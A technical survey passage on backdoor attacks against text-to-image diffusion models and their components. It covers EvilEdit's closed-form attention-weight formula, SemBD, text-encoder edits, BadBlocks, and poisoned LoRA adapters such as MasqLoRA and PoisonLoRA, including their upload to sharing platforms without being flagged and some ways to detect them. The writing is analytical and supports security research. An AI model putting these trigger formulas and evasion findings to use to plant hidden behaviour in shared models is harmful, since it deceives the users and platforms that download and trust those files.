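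None of these classifiers had more than 8% of the available real labels. A developer with plenty of real photographs would need fewer generated ones and might be at less risk, but these experiments don't show whether that is true. As a defence, Al Nahian and colleagues used a separate diffusion model to clean each test picture before one of the classifiers labelled it. This cut the attack's success rate from 99.80% to 18.68%, but it also cut accuracy on normal pictures from 85.56% to 52.62%.

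### Diffusion models that clean a classifier's inputs

Such cleaning is better known as a defence against adversarial inputs, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel them. The defender adds a moderate amount of noise to every incoming picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which also tends to remove the tiny changes. Truong and colleagues warn that an attack on the diffusion model can disable the whole defence.

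Li, Pang and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024). They computed a faint pattern that misleads classifiers and trained the diffusion model to preserve it instead of removing it. The attacker doesn't alter the victim's classifier or need access to it.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 78.4% of patterned pictures after the backdoored model had cleaned them, against 10.4% after an unaltered model had. The 10.4% probably doesn't represent any success for the attack, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the attacker's class anyway. On CIFAR-100, where only a hundredth do, the figure for the unaltered model was 0.8%. When Li and colleagues prepared the pattern on one type of network and attacked a vision transformer, which is quite different, the figure for the backdoored model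 was also only 10.4%, so the attack seems to have failed completely there. The defence still appeared to work in ordinary use, since accuracy fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on normal pictures and from 86.3% to 84.5% on a standard kind of adversarial input.

Some systems use a diffusion model to help prove that small changes cannot alter a label. The system adds random noise of strength σ to many copies of a picture, removes it with the diffusion model and classifies the results. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change to the picture smaller than

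R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Li and colleagues measured how many pictures the system labelled correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. For patterned CIFAR-10 pictures, the backdoor reduced this share from 59.8% to 8.7%, and for normal ones only from 61.4% to 59.8%. The guarantee covers changes to the picture, and it never covered changes to the diffusion model.

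Li and colleagues saw almost no difference between pictures before and after the backdoored model cleaned them. The model restored the pictures well but failed at its user's task of removing whatever misleads the classifier. Whether an output counts as an error can therefore depend on how it is used next.

### What carries over from classifiers

As in the face recognition edit, an attacker who alters a generator can choose which inputs to affect, leave the others nearly unchanged and publish the file as ordinary fine-tuning. But an attack on a generator produces a false answer in the strict sense only if somebody labels the picture or feeds it to a classifier. In those cases, the attack success rate means the same as it did for FaceNet. For a picture that a person will only look at, the rate measures how often a chosen feature appears, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often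 that feature appears in the reference copy's pictures.

Users can also often spot a wrong picture more easily than a wrong classification. Someone who asks a generator for a dog and gets a cat notices at once and will probably try again or switch models, whereas a border guard who sees "no match" may have no reason to doubt it. A cautious attacker therefore has reason to change features that the prompt doesn't specify, or to target pictures that nobody inspects one by one, such as the 10,000 in a synthetic training set.

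The range of possible targets also makes defence harder, and *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) attributes the lack of effective defences to it. A defender can list every label a classifier might wrongly assign, but not every feature an attacker might plant in a picture.

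## Backdoors written directly into the attention weights

An attacker can edit an image generator's weights so that it draws a zebra when a user asks for a cat. The edit uses a formula that researchers first published for correcting generators. It gives new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt guides the denoiser. A weight change computed this way, without training, is called a closed-form edit.

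### A method for correcting concepts

An image generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. Stable Diffusion usually draws roses red, and only 4% of its pictures for "a photo of a CEO" showed women. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) presents TIME, a method for changing such defaults. The user supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME then adjusts the model's cross-attention matrices so that the source prompt produces roughly the keys and values that the destination prompt produced before, while keeping the matrices close to the originals. Editing Stable Diffusion v1.4 took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and changed the matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers, which hold 2.2% of the denoiser's weights.

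Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, such as one that turns dogs green, using CLIP to judge the pictures. The new feature appeared in 88.1% of pictures for the source prompts, up from 10.5%. As intended, it also appeared more often for related prompts such as "a puppy", rising from 12.3% to 69.0%. But for prompts that should have stayed the same, such as "a cat", the share of correct pictures fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. FID did not reflect this decline, and improved slightly over the same edits, from 12.67 to 12.10.

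*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) attributes this interference to TIME protecting the rest of the model by penalising all changes to the matrices equally. An edit that makes doctors female may therefore also make teachers female. The paper's method, UCE, takes a list of concepts to change and a list to preserve. It can erase an artist's style, for instance by giving the artist's name the keys and values of the word "art". After 100 such erasures the FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49, but after 500 it was 72.40.

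*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EMCID, a later closed-form editing method that makes more than 1,000 edits at once. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) lists among UCE's advantages that it needs only the vectors of the concepts and no pictures, so an attacker using UCE would not need pictures either.

### The formula behind EvilEdit

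Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, kept TIME's formula and replaced the source prompt with a trigger and the destination prompt with the attacker's target. Let c_tr be the vector of the trigger, c_ta the vector of the target, and W one of the original key or value matrices. The new matrix W* minimises

‖W*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term is small if the trigger now produces what the target used to produce. The second term sums the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and λ sets how much that sum counts.

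To find the minimum, write Δ for W* − W and set the derivative to zero. With I as the identity matrix, this gives

Δ(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI) = W(c_ta − c_tr)c_trᵀ

Multiplying the row c_trᵀ by the bracket on the left only stretches it by a factor of λ + ‖c_tr‖². Dividing the right-hand side by that factor therefore solves the equation:

W* = W + W(c_ta − c_tr)c_trᵀ / (λ + ‖c_tr‖²)

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank 1. It moves the output of every input v in the same direction, from the trigger's old output towards the target's. The size of the shift depends on c_tr · v, which measures how much v has in common with the trigger.

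In a small example, W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, so every output at first equals its input. With trigger (1, 0), target (0, 1) and λ = 0.1, the edited matrix has rows (0.09, 0) and (0.91, 1). The last column of the table shows a variant of the edit that protects a related word.

| Input | Output after the edit | Output if the edit protects (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the trigger | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.13, 0.87) |
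| (0, 1), the target | (0, 1) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related word | (0.05, 1.35) | (0.53, 0.87) |

The plain edit moves the trigger almost to the target and leaves the target unchanged, because the target is perpendicular to the trigger. It also unintentionally removes nearly all of the related word's first coordinate. If the trigger were "cat", the related word could be "kitten".

Such side effects matter most when the trigger is a phrase. Wang and colleagues mostly used the trigger "beautiful cat", and a user who types only "cat" should still get a cat. Because "cat" or "beautiful" alone could otherwise set off the backdoor, they keep a list of protected words containing each word of the phrase, and add a term ‖W*p − Wp‖² for each word's vector p.

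In the example, protection returns the related word nearly to its old output and weakens the trigger only slightly. But it distorts the target's output, which the plain edit had left intact. The edit now has to act strongly on the trigger and hardly at all on a similar vector, so it relies on the small difference between them and also changes the output of any other vector that lies along that difference. Real prompt vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid affecting other words, but only the words on the list are protected.

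### How well EvilEdit works

Wang and colleagues tested the edit on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with "zebra" as the target. The edit took one second and changed 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. An image classifier detected a zebra in all 1,000 pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat". The edited model's FID on ordinary captions was 16.29, compared with 16.16 for the clean model. In the same comparison, Zhai and colleagues' attack, which trains the denoiser on poisoned pictures, took about 12 hours and succeeded 47.5% of the time.

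A single model could hold five backdoors with a success rate of 99.5%, although its ordinary pictures differed more from the clean model's as the number of backdoors grew. The choice of λ affected ordinary pictures far more than the backdoor. At λ = 0.001 the model became useless, probably because so small a λ barely limits the size of an edit that has to separate similar vectors.

People often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures, which might overwrite a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all the weights of the edited model on captioned Pokémon pictures. After 1,500 steps, the backdoor's success rate was still "up to 90%" according to their introduction, or "up to 80%" according to their results section. By either figure, this much fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoor.

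The 100% comes from one short prompt that closely resembles the phrase used to compute the edit. The text encoder gives "cat" a somewhat different vector in every sentence, and the edit works less well the further that vector is from c_tr. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested EvilEdit with plain "cat" as the trigger in 100 varied prompts, and its success rate was 82%. It also did much more damage to ordinary pictures, with an FID of 45.48 against 19.47 for the clean model. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) again measured a 100% success rate and found no damage by FID. Guo and colleagues' set-up probably explains part of the gap, because the trained backdoors they tested for comparison also had much worse FIDs than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

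### Changing what goes with the cat

After EvilEdit, the prompt "a man feeds a cat" can produce an implausible picture, because the edit replaces the cat with a zebra but leaves everything associated with the cat unchanged. REDEditing, the method of Guo and colleagues, changes related attributes along with the animal. For example, it maps "cats eat fish" to "zebras eat grass". The language model DeepSeek supplies such pairs, and the 20 most closely related go into a closed-form edit along with "cat" and "zebra". The method also preserves the target concept, which protection spoiled in the two-dimensional example.

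They measured what each part of the method adds:

| Method | Success rate | FID (clean model: 19.47) |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 82.0% | 45.48 |
| With related attributes and a preserved target | 86.6% | 33.29 |
| With the two parts of the formula balanced in scale | 88.1% | 30.77 |
| With a final step that moves the trigger's output further from its old value | 91.3% | 25.34 |

The complete edit takes about 7 seconds, compared with 5 for EvilEdit. Guo and colleagues write that the edited model's FID differs from the clean model's by less than 1.3%, but by their own numbers it is 30% higher.

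Changing only the value matrices gave a success rate of 85.9%, and changing only the key matrices gave 78.4%. The higher rate for the value matrices fits their role, which is to carry a word's content. Editing only the first or last layer, as an attacker might do to hide the change, succeeded in less than a third of cases and raised the FID above 100, which means the images were conspicuously bad. The untouched layers still supply cat content, which mixes with the zebra content from the edited layer.

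### A trigger made of meaning

Similar vectors move together, which is a nuisance for EvilEdit but the basis of SemBD, an attack by Chen and colleagues. SemBD's trigger is a scene with a subject, an action, an object and a place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, described in any words. Sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors, and a matrix maps similar vectors to similar outputs. If the vectors of two prompts differ by at most ε, their keys differ by at most ε‖W_K‖ and their values by at most ε‖W_V‖.

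Chen and colleagues train the key and value matrices for 800 steps so that 11 descriptions of the scene yield the keys and values of the target prompt. A second term in the objective keeps the keys and values of fragments of these descriptions close to the originals, much as EvilEdit protects the single words on its list. The objective again consists of squared distances, but Chen and colleagues reduce it step by step instead of solving for the minimum, so SemBD is not a closed-form edit.

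With 100 new descriptions written by the language model GPT-5, the success rate on Stable Diffusion v1.5 was 100%. Incomplete descriptions set off the backdoor 77.8% of the time without the second term and 3.0% with it, though the 3.0% figure seems to come from fragments like those used in training. In a separate test with rewritten prompts that lacked one element, the rate ranged from 3.0% without the object to 17.8% without the place. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the rate reached 37.8% for prompts without the subject. Users who describe nearly the same scene may therefore set off the backdoor by accident, which makes it more likely that someone notices it.

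The wider trigger also changes ordinary pictures more. LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look (0 means identical), was 0.33 for SemBD and 0.19 for EvilEdit when the clean and altered models drew from the same prompt and noise. FID again showed no harm. Detectors that examine prompts caught SemBD less often than most other backdoors in the comparison. SemBD still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean pictures. Pruning half the weights, which sets them to zero, removed the backdoor but doubled the FID to 47.5.

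### The same association in the text encoder

An attacker can also link the trigger to the target before the prompt reaches the denoiser. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) compares an attack on each part of the model. AttnBackdoor trains the key and value matrices of the denoiser for 300 steps on a few pictures of the target, so it can reproduce a particular teddy bear and not just teddy bears in general. SemBackdoor leaves the denoiser alone and edits one matrix in the text encoder, with about 2.3 million weights:

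W* = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k is the input the matrix receives when the encoder reads the trigger, and v is the output the attacker wants. Multiplying both sides by k gives W*k = v, so the edited matrix produces exactly that output for the trigger. C is the covariance matrix of this layer's inputs over 100,000 ordinary texts. The formula has the same form as EvilEdit's, with C⁻¹k in place of c_tr. The factor C⁻¹ makes the change smaller along directions that are prominent in ordinary inputs, which protects many words without the attacker having to list them.

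In the main test, SemBackdoor succeeded in 98.6% of cases and AttnBackdoor in 97.2%. With four other kinds of trigger, including a misspelt word and a nonsense word, the rates were 84.5% to 96.2% for SemBackdoor and 84% to 90% for AttnBackdoor. SemBackdoor changed ordinary pictures less, with an LPIPS of 0.11 against 0.25. SemBackdoor worked best in the first six layers of the encoder and much worse in the last three, where few layers remain to pass the change on.

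Like EvilEdit without its protected words, AttnBackdoor could be activated by an ordinary word from its trigger phrase. When the phrase contained "apple", prompts for an ordinary apple activated the backdoor in 85.3% of cases. Adding clean pictures of apples to the training set cut this to 11.2% and lowered the success rate only from 94.2% to 91.0%. When the model's next user trained a LoRA adapter on it, both AttnBackdoor and SemBackdoor weakened over 7,000 steps, but SemBackdoor weakened faster.

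### Deleting a direction and redirecting one

The face recognition edit of Zehavi and colleagues replaces W with W − x(xᵀW), where x is the direction of the chosen person. Like EvilEdit for a single trigger vector, it adds a matrix of rank 1 and keeps the dimensions of W. Edits with several trigger vectors are still low-rank. *SPEED* (2025) derives the change that UCE makes to a matrix, which can be written as

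Δ = αW(C_* − C₁)C₁ᵀ (αC₁C₁ᵀ + βC₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of C₁ are the vectors to change, the columns of C_* are their replacements, and the columns of C₀ are the vectors to preserve. α and β set the relative weight of replacement and preservation. The rank of Δ can't exceed the number of columns in C₁, no matter how many concepts are preserved.

Zehavi and colleagues delete a direction, so that nothing of x remains in the output. EvilEdit redirects one, so that the trigger yields the target's output. If c_ta and λ are both zero, EvilEdit's formula becomes

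W* = W(I − c_tr c_trᵀ / ‖c_tr‖²)

which is a projection. Deletion is thus the special case of redirection in which the target is nothing. The two edits also act on different sides of W: the face recognition edit removes a direction from its outputs, the feature vectors, while EvilEdit responds to a direction in its inputs, the prompt vectors.

EvilEdit can redirect "cat" to "zebra" without changing "zebra", at least in the plain version of the formula. The face recognition edit changes both of the identities it links. To make Anna and Ben match, it deletes the difference between them, which moves both to a point in the middle. The same operation on "cat" and "zebra" would blend the two words.

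A backdoor in the attention weights also affects related inputs more than an edit to a face recognition model does. The feature vectors of different people are nearly perpendicular, so an edit aimed at one face barely affects others. A text encoder has to place words with related meanings, such as "kitten" and "cat", near one another so that the generator can use their similarity. This makes it harder to change the generator's response to one word without affecting its response to related words.

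A redirection, however, leaves less evidence in the weights than a deletion. Deletion lowers the rank of the matrix, which an inspector can detect without a reference copy. EvilEdit's plain formula multiplies W by a matrix whose determinant is (λ + c_tr · c_ta) / (λ + ‖c_tr‖²). This is 0.09 in the two-dimensional example. It would be zero only by coincidence, so W normally keeps its full rank. An inspector with a reference copy can still subtract the original matrix from the edited one. If the edit used no protected list, the rows of the difference all point along c_tr in every cross-attention layer, which could reveal the trigger.

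Some attacks inspired by editing are easier to see. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, insert a lookup table into models that take pictures as input. When a patch of the picture matches a stored trigger, the table replaces the model's representation of the whole picture. An inspector could notice this added component without examining the weights.

### Which generators these results cover

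All these edits were demonstrated on versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net as the denoiser:

| Attack | What it changes | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices, by formula | v1.5, v2.1 |
| REDEditing | Key and value matrices, by formula | v1.4, v1.5, v2.1, SDXL |
| SemBD | Key and value matrices, by training | v1.5, SDXL |
| AttnBackdoor | Key and value matrices, by training | v1.4, v2.1 |
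| SemBackdoor | One text encoder matrix, by formula | v1.4, v2.1 |

Results are mixed on SDXL, the newest of these models. SemBD averaged a 99.6% success rate over five trigger-target pairs. REDEditing reached 84.6%, with an FID of 92.07, compared with 25.34 on v2.1.

None of the four papers behind these attacks reports a test on a diffusion transformer, the design many current generators use. Wang and colleagues write that EvilEdit can work on any other text-to-image diffusion model because it edits the cross-attention layers, but joint transformers have no separate cross-attention layers. In these models, the vector for "cat" also changes from block to block, so the formula has no single c_tr to use after the first block.

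*Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* acknowledges that an attack on such a model would have to target the self-attention matrices instead and use a different strategy. SemBackdoor might transfer more easily, since transformers also receive their prompt vectors from a text encoder, but many of them have several encoders or a much larger one. Transformers can be backdoored, as Al Nahian and colleagues showed by infecting a copy of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but it is still unknown whether a formula can do this in a second.

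## Backdoors trained into part of a model or an adapter

An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model instead of computing it by formula. This takes longer, but it works on any trainable part, such as a text encoder, the denoiser, or a LoRA adapter that leaves the original checkpoint unchanged. Much of the recent work is about how little an attacker has to train. A small change needs only cheap hardware and fits in a small file that people readily share.

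### An objective with two parts

Most of these attacks start from a copy of the clean model and train it towards two goals at once. Let f₀ be the clean model (or the part under attack) and f the copy. Let x be an ordinary prompt, x⁺ the same prompt with the trigger in it, and y the prompt that the attacker wants the model to follow instead. Training adjusts the weights of f to reduce the average of

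D(f(x), f₀(x)) + β · D(f(x⁺), f₀(y))

over many prompts, where D measures the difference between two outputs and β sets how much the second part counts. Suppose the trigger is "tartan" and the target is a zebra. The first part keeps the output for "a cat on a sofa" where it was. The second moves the output for "a tartan cat on a sofa" to what the clean model gives for "a zebra on a sofa".

EvilEdit has the same two aims, but it limits how much the matrix itself changes. The objective above limits how much the outputs change, so the weights can change a lot as long as ordinary prompts still give ordinary results. This objective also protects more than a short list of words, because the attacker can use a large sample of ordinary prompts, though it may fail on prompts unlike those in the sample.

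Attackers who train the denoiser often don't need f₀ during training. They mix normal pairs of captions and pictures with poisoned pairs, whose captions contain the trigger and whose pictures show the target, and then train as usual. The share of poisoned pairs takes the place of β.

### Text encoders, and how many of them an attacker needs

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) used the two-part objective to train all the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.5's only text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack's trigger as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. The two letters look alike on a screen, but the encoder processes them as different characters.

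If an attacker alters only one of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 (CLIP-L, CLIP-G and the much larger T5-XXL), the denoiser still receives a correct description of the prompt from the other two. Chen and colleagues trained a backdoored version of each encoder separately, then tested all seven combinations with at least one backdoored encoder. For each kind of target, they looked for the smallest set of backdoored encoders that worked as well as all three. They then attacked that set again with MELT, which trains only LoRA adapters for the encoders.

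| What the trigger changes | Encoders needed | Success, training all their weights | Success with MELT | Weights MELT trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| The style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| An action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

The three encoders have 5,584 million weights in total, and MELT trains 0.11% to 0.20% of that number. The attack barely affected ordinary pictures. The FID was 24.46 for the clean model and between 24.29 and 25.01 after the attack. The small differences between the two success columns probably mean little, because the tests of scenes and styles used only 50 captions.

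Only the first target requires T5-XXL, which holds about 85% of the encoder weights. When only the two CLIP encoders were altered, the trigger replaced the whole scene 70% of the time. An object swap works through CLIP-G alone, even though the two clean encoders still encode the original object. This may be partly because the model was trained with some encoders missing, so the denoiser learned to draw things that only one encoder represents. Users who leave out T5-XXL to save memory therefore shouldn't expect protection from the last three attacks in the table.

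The encoder an attacker must alter also depends on the generator. Chen and colleagues report that TWIST (2025), an earlier attack that edits encoder weights directly, made FLUX generate cats in place of dogs by altering only T5-XXL, one of its two encoders.

Actions were the hardest target. The trigger was in the word "pointing", and the attack had to replace pointing with an action in which two things touch. It succeeded only 76% of the time, even with all three encoders altered. Chen and colleagues suggest that the denoiser determines much of the spatial relationship between two figures. Stable Diffusion 3 may also sometimes fail to draw such an action when a user asks for it directly.

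The attacker in this study needs no access to the denoiser or the encoders' original training data, because people often swap encoders in and out of a generator. But the victim has to install the altered encoder and then enter a prompt containing the odd letter. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because users copy prompts from strangers and use tools that rewrite prompts for them.

### Training only some blocks of the denoiser

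BadDiffusion, the attack in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, puts its trigger in the starting noise as a small patch. That suits someone who supplies the noise, but most users of a text-to-image program supply only a prompt. BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, puts its trigger in the prompt and trains the whole denoiser.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, asked whether the whole denoiser is necessary. In their attack, training changes only weights in the half of the U-Net that expands the latent, where the final block proved critical. They compared the cost with that of earlier attacks, using 20,000 training samples and the same graphics card:

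| Attack | Part trained | Weights trained (of 1,066 million) | Memory | Time for one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser and text encoder | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | Some denoiser blocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

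BadBlocks trains 1.7% of the weights. Its five passes through the data take about 7 hours on that card, and Wu and colleagues report that the training also runs on ordinary gaming cards. They also report that BadBlocks uses 30% of the memory and 20% of the time of conventional attacks. Those figures match the comparison with BadT2I, but compared with *Rickrolling the Artist*, BadBlocks uses about four-fifths of the memory and a little under half the time.

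The success rate was 99.95% on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 99.82% on v2.1 and 99.97% on Realistic Vision, another openly available model. FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on v1.5 and fell slightly on the other two. The training also included clean captioned pictures from MS-COCO, a standard collection, which probably moved the models' pictures closer to the reference set, so a lower FID doesn't mean that the backdoor improved the model. Wu and colleagues also report that BadBlocks evades detectors that rely on attention patterns.

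Formula edits to a single layer mostly failed in Guo and colleagues' tests. BadBlocks may succeed by changing a small part of the model because training can adjust every kind of weight in a block, so the rest of the block can adapt to the change. In infected models, the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, changed the most. An inspector who compares only the key and value matrices with a reference copy could therefore miss the largest differences. The BadBlocks target may also be easier to learn, since Wu and colleagues judged success by how closely the output resembled a target image, not by whether the model drew zebras in every setting where a prompt mentions a cat.

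### Backdoors from a handful of pictures

Personalisation teaches a generator a new object, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) used it as an attack that links a trigger to the wrong object, so the attacker no longer needs a large poisoned dataset.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 alongside two others. Personalisation succeeded 82.5% of the time, BadT2I 75.2% and EvilEdit 98.3%. Personalisation did the most damage to ordinary pictures, with an FID of 28.46 compared with about 16 for the other two. These success rates depend heavily on the set-up, and BadT2I had done much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests.

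All of these attacks give the victim an altered model or encoder. Personalisation today often produces a LoRA adapter instead, and people share adapters far more freely than whole models.

### An adapter that does what it advertises

People who make pictures with open models often keep one base model and load several adapters, such as one for a character and another for a painting style. They choose adapters by preview pictures and download counts, and they publish their own combinations. The most popular adapters reach hundreds of thousands of downloads or more. An attacker can also download, combine and publish adapters.

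MasqLoRA, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, hides a backdoor in an otherwise useful adapter. In their main example, the adapter draws a certain kind of car when the prompt contains "car", but draws a cat when it contains "cool car". The attacker needs a public base model, a small set of pictures and modest hardware.

When Lyu and colleagues mixed poisoned pictures into ordinary adapter training, the backdoor worked only 5.4% of the time. The vectors for "car" and the trigger "cool car" are close together, and a low-rank change tends to move both in the same direction, so the training examples for the two phrases conflict. MasqLoRA adds a term to the objective that moves the encoder's vector for the trigger towards "cat" and away from "car". If this term has too much weight, plain "car" starts to produce cats as well.

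The complete method succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over cats, dogs and planes as targets. Its adapter for v1.5 had 28 million weights, about 3% as many as the base model, while a harmless adapter for the same purpose had 11 million. For ordinary prompts, the CLIP score was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for the harmless adapter. The attack succeeded less often, between 75% and 88% of the time, with adapters advertised as producing painting styles and similar looks.

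Lyu and colleagues also suggest a way to check adapters. An inspector measures how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the base model, then loads the adapter and measures again. In their tests, a harmless adapter changed the similarity only slightly, while the backdoored one reduced it drastically. The inspector doesn't need to know the target but must try the right adjective, which is feasible if attackers prefer common words, as Lyu and colleagues expect.

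### PoisonLoRA and changing surroundings

An attacker who publishes an adapter can't know which base model people will use it with, how strongly they will apply it or what else they will load. *When LoRA Betrays* tests one such case, in which several backdoored adapters are loaded together. With four loaded, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. Ordinary pictures also followed their prompts less well.

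Chen, He and colleagues designed their attack, PoisonLoRA, around this uncertainty in *Customization under Fire*, a paper for the security conference CCS 2026. They train the adapter so that the planted behaviour survives small shifts in the weights, because switching the base model or merging adapters also shifts the weights.

They consider two kinds of backdoor, with different victims. In the first, an ordinary word in the prompt makes the adapter add something the user didn't ask for. "Sportswear", for example, adds a brand's logo, and another common word adds a web address in the corner of the picture. The user is the victim. In the second, a secret phrase unlocks content that the sharing platform prohibits. The victim is the platform, and the person who types the phrase is the attacker or the attacker's customer.

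Chen and colleagues experimented with seven popular adapters and eight base models. In the main tests, which covered two variants of each kind of backdoor and five adapters per variant, success rates ranged from 84.8% to 100% and averaged 93%. GPT-4o or a specialised model judged most of the pictures. People then carefully rechecked the rejected pictures but only skimmed the rest, which tends to raise the measured success rate. Wrongly accepted pictures probably had little effect, since the judges' false positive rate was at most 2% on a labelled sample.

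Even with no adapter loaded, the base model DreamShaper put the logo in 13.8% of its pictures for prompts containing "sportswear". The share was between 4.4% and 11% with the original, harmless adapters and above 91% with the poisoned ones.

Planting the logo or the web address used fewer than 20 pictures and took 17 to 25 minutes of training, compared with about 5 minutes for a harmless adapter. Planting the secret phrase took 17 seconds and used no pictures, because for this kind of backdoor PoisonLoRA changes only key and value matrices, much as EvilEdit does.

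The earlier methods did badly under the same restrictions. The attack of Huang and colleagues, confined to an adapter and a small dataset, never exceeded 3.2%. For the logo, that is below what harmless adapters produce. Chen and colleagues didn't include MasqLoRA in their comparison, so it is unclear which of the two recent attacks is stronger.

When people compared pictures from poisoned and original adapters side by side, the poisoned ones won 40% to 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper's claim that planted content almost never appears without the trigger holds for the web address but is weaker for the logo. In the main tests, the logo's rate without the trigger was at most 6 percentage points above the harmless adapter's. On the sharing platforms, it reached 23 to 27 points with some settings of the denoising procedure, often enough that a frequent user would probably notice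 the logo.

### What survives merging

Chen and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive repeated merging of adapters. They merged a poisoned adapter with a harmless one, merged the result with another, and so on. The backdoor succeeded in 100% of pictures after two, three, four and five merges. They mention more than five merges in their abstract, but report tests only up to five. If this held in general, people could pass on a backdoor in their own adapters without knowing it, and deleting the original poisoned adapter wouldn't remove the backdoor from the merged ones.

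How far the result extends depends on how people merge. Two adapters change a weight matrix to

W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂

where α₁ and α₂ are their strengths. If both stay at 1, the poisoned part remains complete however many adapters someone adds. If each merge takes the average of two adapters, the poisoned share halves every time, and after five merges only 1/32 is left.

PoisonLoRA's success depends on the strength at which the adapter is applied. For one adapter with a planted web address, the success rate was 100% at a strength of 0.9, 72% at 0.8, 14% at 0.7 and zero at 0.6. A backdoor like this would be unlikely to survive being averaged with even one other adapter, which would halve its strength, so the five merges probably added the adapters at or near full strength. Chen and colleagues say only that the merge ratio was equal.

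A separate test varied the ratio of the two adapters' weights in a single merge. When both adapters had equal weight, the web address appeared in 97% of pictures if the prompt contained the trigger and the words that activate the two adapters. When the harmless adapter had 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned one, this fell to 72.8%. Without the words that activate the adapters, it was 29.4%. Merging can therefore weaken a backdoor considerably, but a user who doesn't know about it has no reason to choose a ratio that does so.

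Switching base models protected users less. Chen and colleagues trained all the poisoned adapters on DreamShaper and then used them with three other base models on the platform Civitai, where success rates were between 94% and 100%. With four other base models on Liblib, a Chinese platform, the rates were between 83% and 100%. But the adapters were all made for Stable Diffusion v1.5, so these base models are closely related. The tests don't show that a backdoor in an adapter would transfer between less similar designs, and an adapter for v1.5 wouldn't fit the matrices of most newer generators.

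### The tests on real platforms

Only the upload tests in this research took place outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and Liblib and ran them in the platforms' own image generators. Neither platform flagged the files. On Civitai, the success rate ranged from 85% to 100% across adapters, with 100 images for each setting. They tested only the logo and the web address there because the other variants would have broken the platforms' rules.

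Chen and colleagues kept the poisoned adapters private and deleted them afterwards, so no outsider could download one. This protected users, but it also meant that the public never examined the files. They make no claim about what would happen if a platform later rescanned its files, reviewed them after publication or received complaints.

In a separate pilot, harmless variants of popular adapters attracted more than 100 downloads within a day. This suggests that strangers will try an unknown adapter if it resembles a successful one. It doesn't show that a poisoned adapter would spread, because nobody outside the research team merged one or passed it on.

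Chen and colleagues twice reported their findings, with examples, to the safety teams of both platforms. Both platforms acknowledged the reports but gave no details of any planned countermeasures. Chen's team offers its code only to verified researchers and the platforms, on request.

### How practical the danger is

A backdoored adapter affects an ordinary user only if that person chooses the attacker's file over thousands of others, applies it at close to full strength and types the trigger. The pilot makes the first step plausible. The second is likely because adapters come with a recommended strength, which many people will use. The third depends on the trigger. People may type "sportswear" or "cool car" on their own, but hardly anyone types a Cyrillic "o" in an English word by accident, so with that trigger the attacker would also have to get a prepared prompt to the victim.

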